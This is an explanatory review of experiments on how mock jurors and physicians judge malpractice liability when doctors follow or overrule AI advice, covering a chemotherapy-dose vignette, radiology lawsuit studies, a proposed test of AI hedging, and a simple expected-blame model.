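Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The second study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

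Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer, whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Ella was harmed in every version. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
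|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

\* The paper prints 60.07, which is impossible on this scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.

In a study by Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave than when she gave the same dose against its advice. This held for both standard and nonstandard doses. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by 0.29 points, whatever the AI had advised, so the AI's agreement protected a doctor at least as well as following normal practice did. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise a different result, that people judged a doctor less favourably for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But a doctor who rejected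 standard advice also gave a nonstandard dose, so that comparison combines the effect of rejecting the AI's advice with the effect of departing from normal practice.

When the dose was nonstandard, German physicians gave the AI's support even more weight, at 0.76 points. Among German adults, it made a difference of only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

These differences are modest, and every average is above the middle of the scale, so most people did not consider any of the decisions very unreasonable. The ratings also come from one invented case and are not verdicts. The researchers excluded more than 40% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey.

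Mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. According to Penn State, participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

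That could be a reasonable judgment, since a correct AI result shows that the abnormality was detectable and that the radiologist had a warning. But jurors know the outcome, which the radiologist didn't know when reading the scan. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten of them show bleeding. Dismissing the flag would be right for 90 of those scans, but a lawsuit would only involve one of the other ten. Jurors who hear only about that scan will think the AI is more reliable than it is. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates.

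The way a doctor uses the AI also affects blame. *Medical malpractice and AI*, in Radiology Business, describes a later experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second review reduced the blame without helping the patient. Reviewing scans twice might prevent some errors in practice, but this experiment did not test that.

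### If the AI had admitted doubt

No experiments appear to have varied whether an AI stated its uncertainty and then measured blame. The closest research is on error rates, but these describe the whole system, not the uncertainty of a particular answer.

Hedging could shift blame towards doctors who follow the AI and away from those who overrule it. If the doctor follows a hedged answer without ordering a scan and the patient has a clot, his family may blame her more because she had a warning. If she overrules a hedged answer that turns out to be right, they may blame her less than if the chatbot had seemed certain. Hedging could also protect the developer, as a few participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges suspected.

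Researchers could test this by adapting the case of Ella. Each participant would read a version in which the AI's recommendation is worded confidently or tentatively and the doctor either follows or overrules it. Participants would then rate the blame for the doctor, the hospital and the developer on separate scales and decide how much compensation each should pay. The doctor's reason for her decision would have to be the same in every version, because participants may otherwise assume that a doctor who follows a tentative recommendation has checked it.

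### Whether people rely on AI to avoid blame

If people judge doctors more harshly for overruling AI, doctors have a reason to follow it even when they disagree. Suppose a doctor believes that her own choice of treatment has a 60% chance of being right and the AI's has a 40% chance. If she expects one unit of blame for a mistake she made by following the AI and two units for a mistake she made by overruling it, her expected blame is

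0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units if she follows the AI, and

0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units if she overrules it.

She would then avoid more blame by choosing the treatment she thinks is worse. This happens only if the blame for overruling is more than one and a half times the blame for following. The differences in Ella's case look much smaller, so in practice the incentive might matter only when the doctor is almost undecided.

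None of the studies here establishes that people rely on AI more because they expect to shift blame to it. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56% of participants delegated when they could delegate to a machine, compared with 46% when they could delegate to a person. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28), but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real one. People who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests that they were mainly trying to get the right answer. Participants also may not have expected the leniency they received.

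Some indirect evidence suggests that blame matters. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues in which shifting responsibility was a strong motive for delegating to another person. Leib and colleagues cite research by Köbis and colleagues in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated to AI, especially if they could give it a goal without specifying the method. This shows that delegation can make misconduct easier, but not that people accept more wrong advice. Leib and colleagues also cite a study of experienced managers who preferred human advisors to algorithms when they wanted to share responsibility. A wish to share blame could therefore make some people rely on AI less.

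The record a decision leaves may matter to doctors. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, varied whether the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has more reason to agree with a result that a lawyer could later find. But the radiologists knew they were taking part in research and couldn't be sued for a mistake, so the study can't show how strongly a real fear of liability affects them.
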